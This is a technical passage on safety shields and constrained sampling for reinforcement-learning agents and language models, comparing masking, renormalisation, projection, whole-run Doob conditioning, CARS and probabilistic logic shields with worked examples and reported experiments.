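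where π′ is the renormalised policy. When Z(s) is between 0 and 1, q equals π′ only if ρ does. A post-shield therefore matches a mask exactly when its replacements follow the renormalised policy. Redrawing from the base policy until an action passes has this property. Always substituting *wait* does not.

If Z(s) is 0, the renormalised policy is undefined and ρ alone determines the action. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action. If that action passes, nothing changes. If it is rejected, Z(s) is 0 and the policy does not indicate an alternative.

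Some shields evaluate the whole action distribution. Suppose a shield accepts any distribution that adds at most 0.06 to the probability of hitting the crate. *Forward* has a risk of 0.1 and the base policy picks it half the time, so the added risk is 0.05 and the shield leaves the distribution unchanged. If retraining raised the probability of *forward* to 0.7, the added risk would be 0.07, and the shield would remove *forward* altogether. A mask can't reproduce this behaviour, because it permits or forbids *forward* on square 5 regardless of the probability the policy gives it.

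Heck and colleagues tested an additive shield of this kind and an older multiplicative one, the δ-shield, which limits the risk of the agent's distribution to a multiple of the lowest risk achievable from the current state. When that lowest risk is zero, the limit is also zero. The δ-shield therefore behaved exactly like the classical shield on all their benchmarks.

The earlier distributions in a history can also matter. Heck and colleagues give an example in which an action is acceptable only after the less risky of two earlier choices. The shield blocks that action if the agent gave the riskier choice any probability, even in runs where it drew the less risky one, because the safety limit applies to the policy's total probability of failure, which includes the runs where the agent takes both risks. A mask based only on the current state cannot make this distinction. They also prove that,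 even with full histories, no shield that tolerates some risk can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

### Replacing a rejected action

Krasowski and colleagues find two main rules in the literature for replacing a rejected action. The shield either picks a permitted action uniformly at random or uses a failsafe action, usually from a controller that engineers have already proved safe.

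Random replacement raises the probability of every permitted action by the same amount, which encourages the agent to explore but ignores what the policy has learned about which of those actions are good. A failsafe action requires less computation, but the agent may overuse it. Suppose a deterministic policy always proposes *forward* on square 5 and the failsafe action is *wait*. The robot waits, the policy proposes *forward* again, and the robot never leaves the square. With random replacement, it has a one in three chance of creeping away at each step.

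Other rules use more information. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one that passes, or a random one if none does. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes a method by Shao and colleagues that samples new actions near the rejected one and takes the closest that passes, with a failsafe action in reserve. Fisac and colleagues choose the replacement that steers the system as far as possible from the unsafe region, which they argue works better than a minimal correction when the model of the real world is uncertain.

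The replacement action can also come from a learned policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes recovery policies, which agents train specifically to get out of risky situations. These policies help when recognising danger is easier than finding the best overall behaviour, but they lack the proof that a verified failsafe controller has.

### Projecting to the nearest permitted action

Action projection replaces a rejected action a with the closest action that passes:

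ã = argmin dist(a, â) over all â with φ(s,â) = 1

The method requires a distance between actions, and discrete actions often have no obvious one. For the robot, engineers could compare the average number of squares each action covers. The average is 1.1 for *forward*, 1 for *creep* and 0 for the other two, so *creep* is the closest replacement for *forward*.

Continuous actions such as speeds have a natural distance. Engineers often define the permitted set with a control barrier function, a function h(s) that is positive or zero wherever the system is safe. The barrier condition limits how fast h can fall:

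dh/dt ≥ −α(h(s))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As the system approaches the edge of the safe region, h approaches zero, and so does the rate at which h is allowed to decrease. A system that starts inside the region can therefore never leave it.

Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from the stairs. If x is its distance from them in metres, h = x − 0.5. Driving towards the stairs at speed v reduces h at the rate v. If α(h) is simply h, in metres per second, the condition becomes

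v ≤ x − 0.5

At 1.5 metres from the stairs, the speed limit is 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 1.4 metres per second, projection reduces it to 1. At 1 metre from the stairs, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

A robot that always drives at the limit keeps getting closer to the half-metre line without crossing it. If it starts one metre from the line, it is 0.37 metres away after one second and 0.14 after two. A real controller updates the speed at intervals, but this is still safe in this example if the intervals are no longer than one second.

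The speed limit also falls from 1 to 0.14 metres per second during those two seconds. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same side effect in their experiments. Projecting an action onto the edge of the permitted set often led to a state with a smaller permitted set, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with almost no choice of action.

#### Several dimensions

The method extends to systems of the form ds/dt = m(s) + b(s)a, in which the action has a linear effect on how the state changes. The barrier condition is then a linear constraint on the action. Finding the nearest action in ordinary (Euclidean) distance is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. With a single constraint c·a ≤ k, there is even a formula:

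ã = a − max(0, (c·a − k)/‖c‖²) c

If the two-rotor drone's total thrust must not exceed 10 newtons and the policy proposes 8 and 6, the excess is 4. The formula takes 2 from each rotor, giving 6 and 4. The thrusts still differ by 2, so the correction limits the climb without changing the tilt.

Engineers can allow for disturbances by tightening the constraint. If a slope could add up to 0.1 metres per second to the robot's speed, the limit at 1.5 metres from the stairs would be 0.9. Finding h is the difficult part, especially when obstacles move.

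Another approach is model predictive control, in which an optimiser repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions. The plan must keep the system safe and end in a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The optimiser looks for such a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. If it finds none, the agent continues with its previous plan. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this kind of fallback because, in their experience, small numerical errors can leave the optimiser without a solution.

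#### Why probability collects on the boundary

The closest permitted action to a rejected one lies on the boundary of the permitted set. If it lay in the interior, a small step towards the rejected action would stay in the set and be closer. Projection therefore moves all of the policy's probability of choosing a rejected action onto the boundary.

In the earlier example, the robot draws its speed from a normal distribution centred on 1 metre per second, and the check permits speeds from 0 to 1. Half of the probability lies above 1 and about 2% lies below 0, so after projection the robot drives at exactly 1 metre per second half the time and stands still about 2% of the time. The other 48% of the probability stays where it was. Truncation would instead spread the rejected probability over the whole interval.

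Among rules that keep to the limits, projection minimises the average change in speed, at 0.20 metres per second. Truncation minimises the KL divergence from the base policy, at 0.74 nats. Projection's divergence is infinite because the base policy gives zero probability to any single exact speed.

Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent learning under projection explores the boundary of the set of verified actions far more than its interior, which may cause problems for algorithms that assume the actions came from the current policy. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the set, with a margin that the agent could learn.

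### Comparing the rules

The next table applies the main rules to the robot on square 5, where the rejected action has probability 0.5. Sharing this probability equally among the permitted actions adds 0.167 to each, which gives the same distribution as random replacement. For the failsafe rule, suppose engineers have made opening the door the standard response to danger because it alerts a member of staff. Projection replaces the rejected action with *creep*.

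The last two columns give the average number of squares the robot moves in one step and the expected penalty for the draught from the door. The penalty is 10 each time the door opens. Under the base policy, the two values would be 0.85 and 0.5.

| Rule | creep | wait | open door | KL from base (nats) | Squares moved | Draught penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalise | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
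| Share equally | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Failsafe (*open door*) | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.550 | 1.32 | 0.30 | 5.5 |
| Project onto *creep* | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

All four rules move the same amount of probability and differ only in where they put it. The failsafe rule has by far the largest divergence because it moves all of that probability to the action the base policy was least likely to choose, making it 11 times as likely. KL divergence rises much more when probability is added to a rare action than when the same amount is added to a common one.

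Projection has a higher divergence than renormalisation but does better in the last two columns. Its progress is close to the base policy's because *creep* does nearly the same thing as *forward*. Its low penalty is partly luck, because if creeping caused the damage instead of the door, the expected penalty would be 8 under projection, 6 under renormalisation and 3 under the failsafe rule. Engineers who know which actions resemble each other and which have hidden costs can use that knowledge to choose a replacement. Without it, renormalisation has the advantage of minimising the largest factor by which any action's probability grows. Here, no permitted action becomes more than twice as likely, compared with 2.7 times under projection, 4.3 under equal sharing and 11 under the failsafe rule. However, equal sharing adds the least probability to any one action, with a maximum of 0.167.

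### Equal sharing in offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such records and apply it using equal sharing. They assume knowledge of which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not of the transition probabilities.

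They first estimate each transition probability and put an interval around it. If the agent took an action N times in a state, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

where δ_T is the permitted chance that this one interval misses the true value. These chances add up to at most 0.1 over the whole model in their experiments, so all the intervals are correct at once with a probability of at least 90%. The next step is to find, for each action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first. "Worst case" means the least favourable transition probabilities that the intervals allow, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The action passes if this probability is above 1 − θ.

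Suppose the robot only has to avoid the crate, its model has 20 uncertain transitions, and θ is 0.2. In the records, *forward* makes the robot slide one time in ten. With 100 records of *forward* on square 5, the interval reaches 0.27, so the action fails. With 1,000 records, the interval reaches only 0.15, so the action passes.

The shield then corrects the baseline policy, which produced the records. If the baseline is the robot's usual policy and *forward* fails, equal sharing gives *creep* 0.467, *wait* 0.317 and *open door* 0.217. An existing algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), then improves the corrected policy. It keeps the baseline's probability for any action with too few records and moves the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value.

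If the records rarely include *open door*, SPIBB keeps its probability at 0.217 and might give the other 0.783 to *creep*. SPIBB is meant to stay close to the baseline where data are scarce, but the original baseline opened the door with a probability of only 0.05. Equal sharing has made this rarely recorded action more than four times as likely. Renormalisation would have doubled its probability to 0.10.

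#### The guarantee and the results

With a probability of at least 90%, every action the shield permits has a true chance of at least 1 − θ of meeting the safety requirement if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The final policy uses only permitted actions, but it is not guaranteed to meet the requirement with probability 1 − θ, because it may take further risks later. The shield's guarantee also assumes that at least one action passes in every state. SPIBB separately guarantees that its result will probably not be much worse than the baseline, but with the shield, that baseline is the corrected one.

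Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded versions of SPIBB and DUIPI, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes. They used four simulated tasks with between 26 and about 118,000 states and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones with small datasets, and the gap generally narrowed as the datasets grew. The benefit was largest in the worst runs. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size.

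The shielded methods were sometimes safe because their policies did very little. On a frozen lake with holes, the policies they learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. More data could also make the corrected baseline worse, because the intervals narrowed, more of the risky actions passed, and the baseline started using them again.

These results support shielding, but they don't show that equal sharing is a good rule. Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded methods with unshielded ones and did not try renormalisation or any other way of correcting the baseline. The shield also had information about which transitions were possible, which may explain part of its advantage when data were scarce.

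#### The same shield during learning

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) adapts the shield for an agent that learns by acting. The shield recalculates the intervals and the list of permitted actions from new data, by default every 1,000 episodes. The agent follows a deterministic policy apart from occasional random exploration, so there are no action probabilities to redistribute. The formal definition doesn't specify which permitted action replaces a rejected one, but the paper's program uses the one with the highest Q-value.

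At first, the shield cannot distinguish dangerous actions from those the agent has hardly tried. Blocking both can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick at random from all actions, including those the shield rejects, on 5% of steps. This makes training less safe but lets the agent learn more.

In a task where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, the final policy of an unshielded agent crashed in 99% of episodes and earned an average reward of 30. With the adaptive shield, the agent crashed in 4% of episodes and earned 8. With a shield that used the true transition probabilities, it crashed at a similar rate, 4.5%, but earned 20. Much of the reward lost with the adaptive shield was therefore due to not knowing the probabilities.

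In an aircraft task, cautious shields that assumed the worst case within each interval led to riskier final policies than shields that assumed the best case. The agent found an imperfect route early and gathered data about it, which made that route look safer than the alternatives. The cautious shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed.

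## Conditioning on the whole run instead of each step

Renormalisation and shields correct one choice at a time. Another approach starts from complete runs. The base policy already gives every run a probability, so the constraint can delete the invalid runs and scale up the rest:

P\*(run) = P(run) / P(valid) for a valid run, and 0 for any other

P(valid) is the total probability that the base policy gives to valid runs. The formula renormalises over runs instead of actions, so it also preserves the probability ratios between valid runs and minimises the KL divergence from the base policy's distribution.

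The easiest way to draw from P\* is rejection sampling, which resamples whole runs until one is valid. This takes 1/P(valid) runs on average, and it only works where failed runs can be discarded before they do any harm. That is possible when a language model writes drafts that nobody has read yet, but not when a robot might collide with something during a run.

### A fork in the corridor

Suppose the robot's corridor splits in two, and the base policy turns left or right with probability 0.5 each. Crates fill the left branch except for one clear path, which the base policy then takes with probability 0.01. The right branch has one crate, which the base policy avoids with probability 0.99. A run is valid if the robot hits nothing.

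A step-by-step check allows both turns because each leaves a safe way to continue. The masked robot therefore turns left half the time, and the check then forces it onto the clear path.

| Run | Base policy | Mask at each step | Whole-run conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, clear path | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| left, collision | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| right, no collision | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| right, collision | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

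Half of the base policy's runs are valid, and only one in a hundred of those goes left. Whole-run conditioning keeps that proportion by doubling the probability of both valid runs. Masking makes the left run 100 times as likely and the right run only 1.01 times as likely. Over complete runs, the KL divergence from the base policy is 2.31 nats under masking and 0.69 under whole-run conditioning. Masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, but here the total change is much larger than necessary.

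A stricter check would not solve the problem. Rejecting the left turn would reduce its probability to 0, when the target is 0.01.

### The correction at each step

An agent has to choose its actions one by one, so it needs a policy that produces P\* without waiting for the end of the run. Let g(s) be the probability that the base policy, with no constraint, finishes validly from state s, and let g(s,a) be the same probability after it takes action a. The corrected policy is

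π\*(a|s) = π(a|s) · g(s,a) / g(s)

At the fork, g is 0.01 after a left turn, 0.99 after a right turn and 0.5 before the turn. The corrected probability is 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.01 for left and 0.5 × 0.99 / 0.5 = 0.99 for right. The corrected probabilities always sum to 1 because g(s) is by definition the average of g(s,a) over the base policy's choices.

To see that these choices produce P\*, suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome, so that g(s,a) is just g of the next state. Multiplying the policy's probabilities along a run of n steps gives

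∏ₜ π\*(aₜ|sₜ) = P(run) · g(s₁)/g(s₀) · g(s₂)/g(s₁) · … · g(sₙ)/g(sₙ₋₁) = P(run) · g(sₙ)/g(s₀)

The ratios telescope: each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving g(sₙ)/g(s₀). Since g(sₙ) is 1 if the run is valid and 0 otherwise, and g(s₀) is P(valid), the result is P\*. In the robot's left run, the ratios are 0.01/0.5 and 1/0.01. In its right run, they are 0.99/0.5 and 1/0.99. Both pairs multiply to 2.

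Mathematicians call this correction the Doob transform, after Joseph Doob. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) describes the classical result that the transformed process produces the same collection of runs as running the original process and filtering afterwards, while changing the dynamics no more than necessary.

Masking uses the same formula but sets g(s,a) to 1 for every action after which a valid finish is still possible. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gives the right probabilities at a step only if all the permitted actions have the same chance of a valid finish. This is why masking causes no error in a run of fixed length where Z is 0.9 in every state. The error is largest when some permitted actions have almost no chance of a valid finish.

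#### Calculating the chance of a valid finish

When the environment has a manageable number of states and known transition probabilities, a program can easily calculate g by working backwards from the end. The value of g is 1 at a valid end and 0 at an invalid one, and each earlier value is an average of later ones. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of steps, states and actions.

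A language model's next choice can depend on everything it has written so far. The program therefore cannot merge two histories that leave the robot on the same square, because the model may behave differently after each. With five actions and 50 steps, there are about 10³⁵ action sequences. Nie and colleagues prove that calculating g exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, the family that describes nested structures such as program code. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions to a problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. The result holds even for a model that ignores context.

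An estimate of g(s,a) can replace the exact value. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, the probability of any set of next actions is off by at most δ/(ḡ − δ), where ḡ is the average of g under the masked policy. At the fork ḡ is 0.5, so errors of up to 0.05 change the robot's choice probabilities by at most about 0.11. If ḡ were one in a million, the estimates would have to be accurate to well within a millionth for the bound to be useful.

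### Grammars and language models

Most work on whole-run conditioning concerns text, where a run is a string of tokens and a grammar determines which strings are valid. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out the problem for language models in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, where they call g "expected future grammaticality".

Their example grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out, for a grammar of this kind, that if a model chose each digit by coin flip, all 17 valid strings should be equally likely, at 1/17 each. A masked model would instead start with 0 half the time and then have to continue with zeros, so 00000 would have a probability of 1/2 and each of the other valid strings 1/32.

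Park and colleagues tested the grammar on a real model, Mixtral, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a grammar, about 90% of the model's strings ended in 1. With masking, only 30% did, because the mask often led the model into a branch where no valid string ends in 1.

Nie and colleagues measured the effect as a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the masked and conditioned robot at the fork, it is 0.49. When the language model Qwen3-8B had to write balanced brackets, the distance between the masked and target distributions was 0.996. This is an extreme test, since the unconstrained model would produce a valid string only about once in 10 million attempts. For small sets of valid strings in JSON,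 a common data format, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

#### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues' ASAp algorithm starts as ordinary masking. After each sample, it adds up the probability that the mask removed and lowers its estimates of g for the sample's prefixes. A single draw of 00000 corrects the estimate for strings that start with 0, because 00000 is the only valid one. In their illustration, the estimate drops from 1 to less than one in a billion. The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them as samples accumulate.

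ASAp can converge slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks in program synthesis and sentence parsing, and on some tasks ASAp had barely improved by the end. It was closer to the target than masking on the two kinds of programming task but slightly further away on parsing. Its effect on correctness also varied. It produced 1,588 correct answers on one programming task, where masking produced 12, but only 69 on another, where masking produced 363 because it happened to favour the most likely answer.

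*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compares the two methods by how far back the sampler goes after an error. Masking returns to just before the bad token, while ASAp returns to the beginning. The paper's method usually returns to a recent point where the model was uncertain, which is faster than ASAp and stays closer to the target distribution than masking.

Another option is to look ahead. On a bracket task where masking was 0.418 from the target, Nie and colleagues reduced the distance to 0.359 by checking how much probability would survive one token later. The exact calculation reduced it to 0.014. The one-token check is only a partial correction, and on some JSON tasks it did worse than masking alone.

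### Exact samples from stored dead ends

ASAp returns every string it draws, including the early ones drawn with poor estimates. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with CARS, a form of rejection sampling that records prefixes with no valid completion and excludes them from later draws.

CARS starts by drawing from the unconstrained model. When a string fails, CARS stores the shortest prefix that made it invalid, along with every other invalid token it could have drawn along the way. For the next attempt, it calculates the probability of avoiding all the stored prefixes and applies the Doob transform with that probability in place of g. This takes little compute because only the stored prefixes need a calculation. Everywhere else, CARS keeps the model's probabilities unchanged, and a final check discards invalid strings.

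Every accepted string, including the first, follows P\* exactly because the memory contains no valid strings. Ruling out some invalid strings early and the rest at the end gives the same distribution as ruling them all out at the end. The memory affects only how many attempts fail. That number cannot increase as the memory grows, although later samples tend to reduce it less than earlier ones.

Storing the neighbouring dead ends makes a large difference. Parys and colleagues give the example of the failed string "0++" in a small grammar for sums such as 1+0+1. Storing only that prefix removes about 0.09 of the probability of failure, while storing its invalid neighbours too removes more than 0.6. When they generated test files for database software, the simpler version, which stores only the failed prefix, still rejected over 99% of its draws after 1,000 samples, while CARS's rejection rate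 had fallen to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples.

#### Dead ends that depend on the state

CARS can handle an agent that calls software tools, provided each stored prefix includes the tools' outputs as well as the agent's actions. But it has to detect the same dead end again in every history that leads to it. For example, if issuing a refund is pointless whenever the customer does not own the order, CARS has to detect this separately after each possible sequence of earlier steps.

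*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) instead stores general rules, each recording that a particular continuation never leads to a valid finish from any history in a particular kind of state. The algorithm adds rules only between attempts. For each attempt, it calculates the probability of avoiding every dead end the rules cover and samples with the Doob transform. By the same argument as for CARS, the accepted runs follow P\* exactly, as long as no rule covers a valid run.

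Shihab and colleagues' main test is a customer-service task with five actions and at most six steps. A valid run makes exactly one refund, after authenticating the customer, reading a record and confirming who owns the order. Only three in 1,000 runs of the base policy are valid. The task is small enough to list every run, so they could calculate each method's exact distribution instead of estimating it from samples.

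They compared Stateful CARS with the strongest masking method they could build. The mask used the full state, including the confirmed ownership, and rejected every action that made a valid finish impossible. It never produced an invalid run, but its distribution was 0.742 from the target. Weighting the same actions by their chance of a valid finish reduced the distance to less than 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The mask's error therefore did not come from missing information about the state.

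With small Qwen language models as the base policy, masking was 0.36 to 0.97 away from the target in the eight settings where valid runs were rarest. Stateful CARS still matched the target to about 10⁻¹⁶ when the probability of a valid run was 6 × 10⁻⁸. At that probability, plain rejection sampling would need about 17 million runs to find a valid one.

The method's calculation visits every history the agent could reach, so in the worst case it grows exponentially with the number of steps. When Shihab and colleagues gave ordinary CARS the same observations and let both methods store dead ends equally thoroughly, Stateful CARS needed slightly more sampling steps per valid run, 7.36 against 6.93. An earlier comparison had favoured Stateful CARS only because the CARS baseline could not use the agent's observations, and they withdrew that claim. With a Qwen model as the policy, there was no clear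 difference in steps. Stateful CARS did use about a sixth of the memory. The experiments are strong evidence that the method samples from the right distribution on small tasks, but they give little reason to prefer it to CARS.

### An agent cannot condition the world's luck

The telescoping argument assumed that actions have certain outcomes, as they do when a language model adds a token to a text. In a world with chance events, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of those events as well:

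T\*(s,a,s′) = T(s,a,s′) · g(s′) / g(s,a)

The runs in P\* thus combine the corrected policy with luckier transitions than the real environment has. Among the valid runs that start on square 2 of the original corridor, some robots go *forward* and none of them slides down the stairs, but a real robot that copies their choices will still slide one time in ten.

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a base probability of 0.5. One is a gamble that succeeds 10% of the time, and the other is a sure action that always succeeds. The base policy succeeds with probability 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Given success, the probability that the agent gambled is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. An agent that follows the conditioned policy therefore gambles about 9% of the time and loses nine in ten of those gambles, so it fails about 8% of the time, even though it could avoid every failure by always taking the sure action.

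Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the cause of the problem in the broader setting where agents condition on high reward. Conditioning this way treats the agent as if it had some control over chance events. A single very good outcome can then dominate an action's value even if bad outcomes are likely, which leads to risk-seeking behaviour.

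Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show the effect in agents that learn by imitating successful runs. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while one of the gambles sometimes gives 1 but loses 2.5 on average. An agent that imitates the runs that earned 1 takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data does not help, because the examples it imitates never include runs in which the gamble lost. Paster et al. prove that imitation of this kind reliably reaches a goal only if reaching it gives no information about how chance events turned out.

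#### Keeping the world fixed

Levine's remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and look for the policy whose runs come closest to the target. Under a yes/no constraint, the target gives failed runs zero probability, so any policy that risks failure has infinite KL divergence from the target. The closest policy therefore never risks failure. In a one-step problem, it is the renormalised policy under a check that rejects every action with any risk. If every available action carries some risk, all policies are infinitely far from the target and the method gives no answer.

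Paster and colleagues change the goal instead. Their method groups runs so that a run's group gives no information about its luck, then conditions on the group's average result. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in a version of the puzzle 2048.

A simulator can also change the probabilities of events the agent doesn't control. Shihab and colleagues built a refund task with two hidden situations, one of which accounts for 90% of the valid runs. Drawing the situation at its natural rate left the accepted runs 0.395 from the target, because the two situations came up equally often. Drawing it with corrected probabilities removed the error. In a real deployment, the agent cannot choose which customer it gets, so Shihab and colleagues suggest treating such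 outcomes as given and conditioning only on the agent's responses.

#### The defenders' reply

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that a conditioned policy never succeeds less often than the base policy, although he accepts that it copies the actions of successful runs and "cannot re-create the luck". In the example with the gamble, conditioning raises the success rate from 55% to 92%.

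Russo also gives a formula for the size of the improvement. At any state, the success probability rises by at least the fraction

I(s) = ( standard deviation of g(s,a) / average of g(s,a) )²

where both quantities are taken over the base policy's choices. For the gamble, the standard deviation is 0.45 and the average is 0.55, so I is 0.67. Since 0.55 × 1.67 is 0.92, the bound is exact in this one-step case.

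On this account, the bad results come from a mismatch between the event the agent conditions on and the objective it is judged on. Paster and colleagues conditioned their agent on a payoff of 1 but judged it on its average payoff, which includes the losses. A safety constraint need not have this mismatch, because avoiding a violation can be both the condition and the objective.

The formula also implies that conditioning barely changes the policy when the actions have similar chances of success. Russo gives an example with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, where conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible improvement. Actions in safety problems often have similar chances of success, because even a risky action usually turns out fine. On square 2, with one step left in the run, the base policy falls down the stairs 5% of the time. Conditioning reduces this only to 4.7%, while a check that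 rejects *forward* reduces it to zero.

Each round of conditioning divides the odds of the gamble by ten, so the failure rate falls from 8% to 0.9% and then to 0.09%. But each round also moves the policy further from the original one, and the reason for conditioning was to stay close to that policy.

The reply therefore rebuts the objection that conditioning makes an agent more reckless than its base policy, but not the objection that it leaves risks the agent could avoid. Where chance events matter, engineers still need a sound check. They can combine this check with conditioning by removing the actions that fail it and then weighting the rest by g.

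### When fidelity to the base policy matters

At the fork, masking and conditioning are equally safe because the robot hits nothing under either. They differ only in how often the robot takes each safe route. Whether conditioning is worth the extra computation depends on what the runs are for.

Fidelity is most important when someone needs many samples and their relative frequencies matter. Parys and colleagues give the examples of proposing new molecules and of fuzzing, or testing software with large numbers of varied inputs. A mask that keeps steering the model toward a small part of the valid set makes the samples less varied. In their experiments, test files from CARS exercised more of the database software than files from approximate methods. Shihab and colleagues add the examples of uncertainty estimates and self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times and the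 most common answer is chosen. A biased sampler could change which answer is most common.

A different reason comes from robotics. *CS-Pi* (2026), a method for applying new constraints to a trained robot policy, requires actions to be plausible as well as safe, because an action the policy would almost never choose may be jerky, physically infeasible or wrong for the task. The left run at the fork raises the same concern, because the base policy hardly ever follows the clear path and engineers therefore have little evidence about how well the robot handles it.

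The case for fidelity is weaker when the base policy is poor, or when the user wants one good answer instead of a representative sample. Oddly, g also counts mistakes that the constraint will prevent, because it measures how likely the *unconstrained* policy is to finish validly. Even if the left branch were a much shorter way to the desk, the conditioned robot would still avoid it 99% of the time because of collisions that the check would prevent.

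## Weighting actions by how likely they are to be safe

A yes/no check treats a slight danger and a near-certain one alike. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) argues that this discards information, because safety is a matter of degree and real sensors are noisy. In one of the paper's test games, the sensors might put the probability of fire on the four squares around the agent at 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A yes/no shield needs definite facts, so it rounds these to 1, 0, 0 and 0. The agent can then step onto the square with a 40% chance of fire as freely as onto one with a 10% chance.

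### The probabilistic logic shield

Yang and colleagues keep the probabilities and use them as weights. If p(s,a) is the probability that action a is safe in state s, the shielded policy is

π⁺(a|s) = p(s,a) π(a|s) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_b p(s,b) π(b|s)

Z(s) is now the probability that the base policy picks a safe action. If every p(s,a) is 0 or 1, then p is the predicate φ and the formula is ordinary renormalisation. In general, π⁺(a|s) is the probability that the base policy picked a, given that its choice was safe. The method therefore conditions on safety as in the previous section, but over one step instead of a whole run.

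To get p, engineers write the safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In the paper's driving example, a sensor reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards it. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The program only has to describe the parts of the world that affect safety.

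Suppose the delivery robot can go forward, creep or wait, and the probability of a spill ahead, estimated from its camera, is 0.4. If there is a spill, the robot always crashes when it goes forward and crashes with probability 0.25 when it creeps. *Forward* is therefore safe with probability 0.6 and *creep* with probability 0.9.

| Action | Base probability | Probability safe | Product | Weighted policy | Threshold of 0.9 |
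|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0 |
| creep | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| wait | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.73, so the base policy has a 27% chance of crashing. Weighting reduces this to 23%. A check that rounded the camera's 0.4 down to "no spill" would pass all three actions and leave the risk at 27%. The last column also uses the unrounded probabilities, but passes only actions that are at least 90% safe and renormalises, which reduces the crash risk to 7.5%.

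#### Why weighting never makes a step less safe

The shielded policy's probability of a safe action is the average of p under π⁺. Writing E and Var for the average and variance under the base policy,

Σ_a p(s,a) π⁺(a|s) = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

The second equality holds because E[p²] = Var(p) + E[p]². This is the one-step case of Russo's formula for the gain from conditioning. Variance is never negative, so the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy at that step if the probabilities are right. For the robot, the variance is 0.026, and dividing it by 0.73 gives the gain of about 0.036.

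A threshold on p has the same property, because removing the actions least likely to be safe can only raise the average. So the proof is no reason to prefer weighting to a threshold.

The weighted robot still goes forward almost half the time because the formula trades safety against closeness to the base policy. For any distribution q over the actions,

D(q‖π) − Σ q(a) ln p(s,a) = D(q‖π⁺) − ln Z(s)

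The right-hand side is smallest when q is π⁺. The shielded policy therefore minimises the KL divergence from the base policy plus an average penalty of −ln p(s,a) per action. The penalty for *forward* is only 0.51 nats. An action's penalty is infinite when its p is zero, so the shielded policy completely removes only actions that are certain to be unsafe.

#### Experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: collecting stars among fixed fires, a version of Pac-Man, and car racing. Each task had two versions, and they trained every agent five times for 600,000 steps. Their full method also penalises unsafe policies during training. The next table shows their results with noisy sensors, averaged over the six versions after they rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1.

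| Method | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Yes/no shield | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Yes/no shield that sometimes accepts any action | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Weighting alone | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Weighting and training penalty | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The full method had the fewest violations, but much of the improvement came from the penalty. Weighting alone earned the highest return but was only slightly safer on average than the yes/no shield. The averages are rough because each task has its own scale. In the easier star game, the yes/no shield had no violations even with noisy sensors, while weighting alone had a violation score of 0.29.
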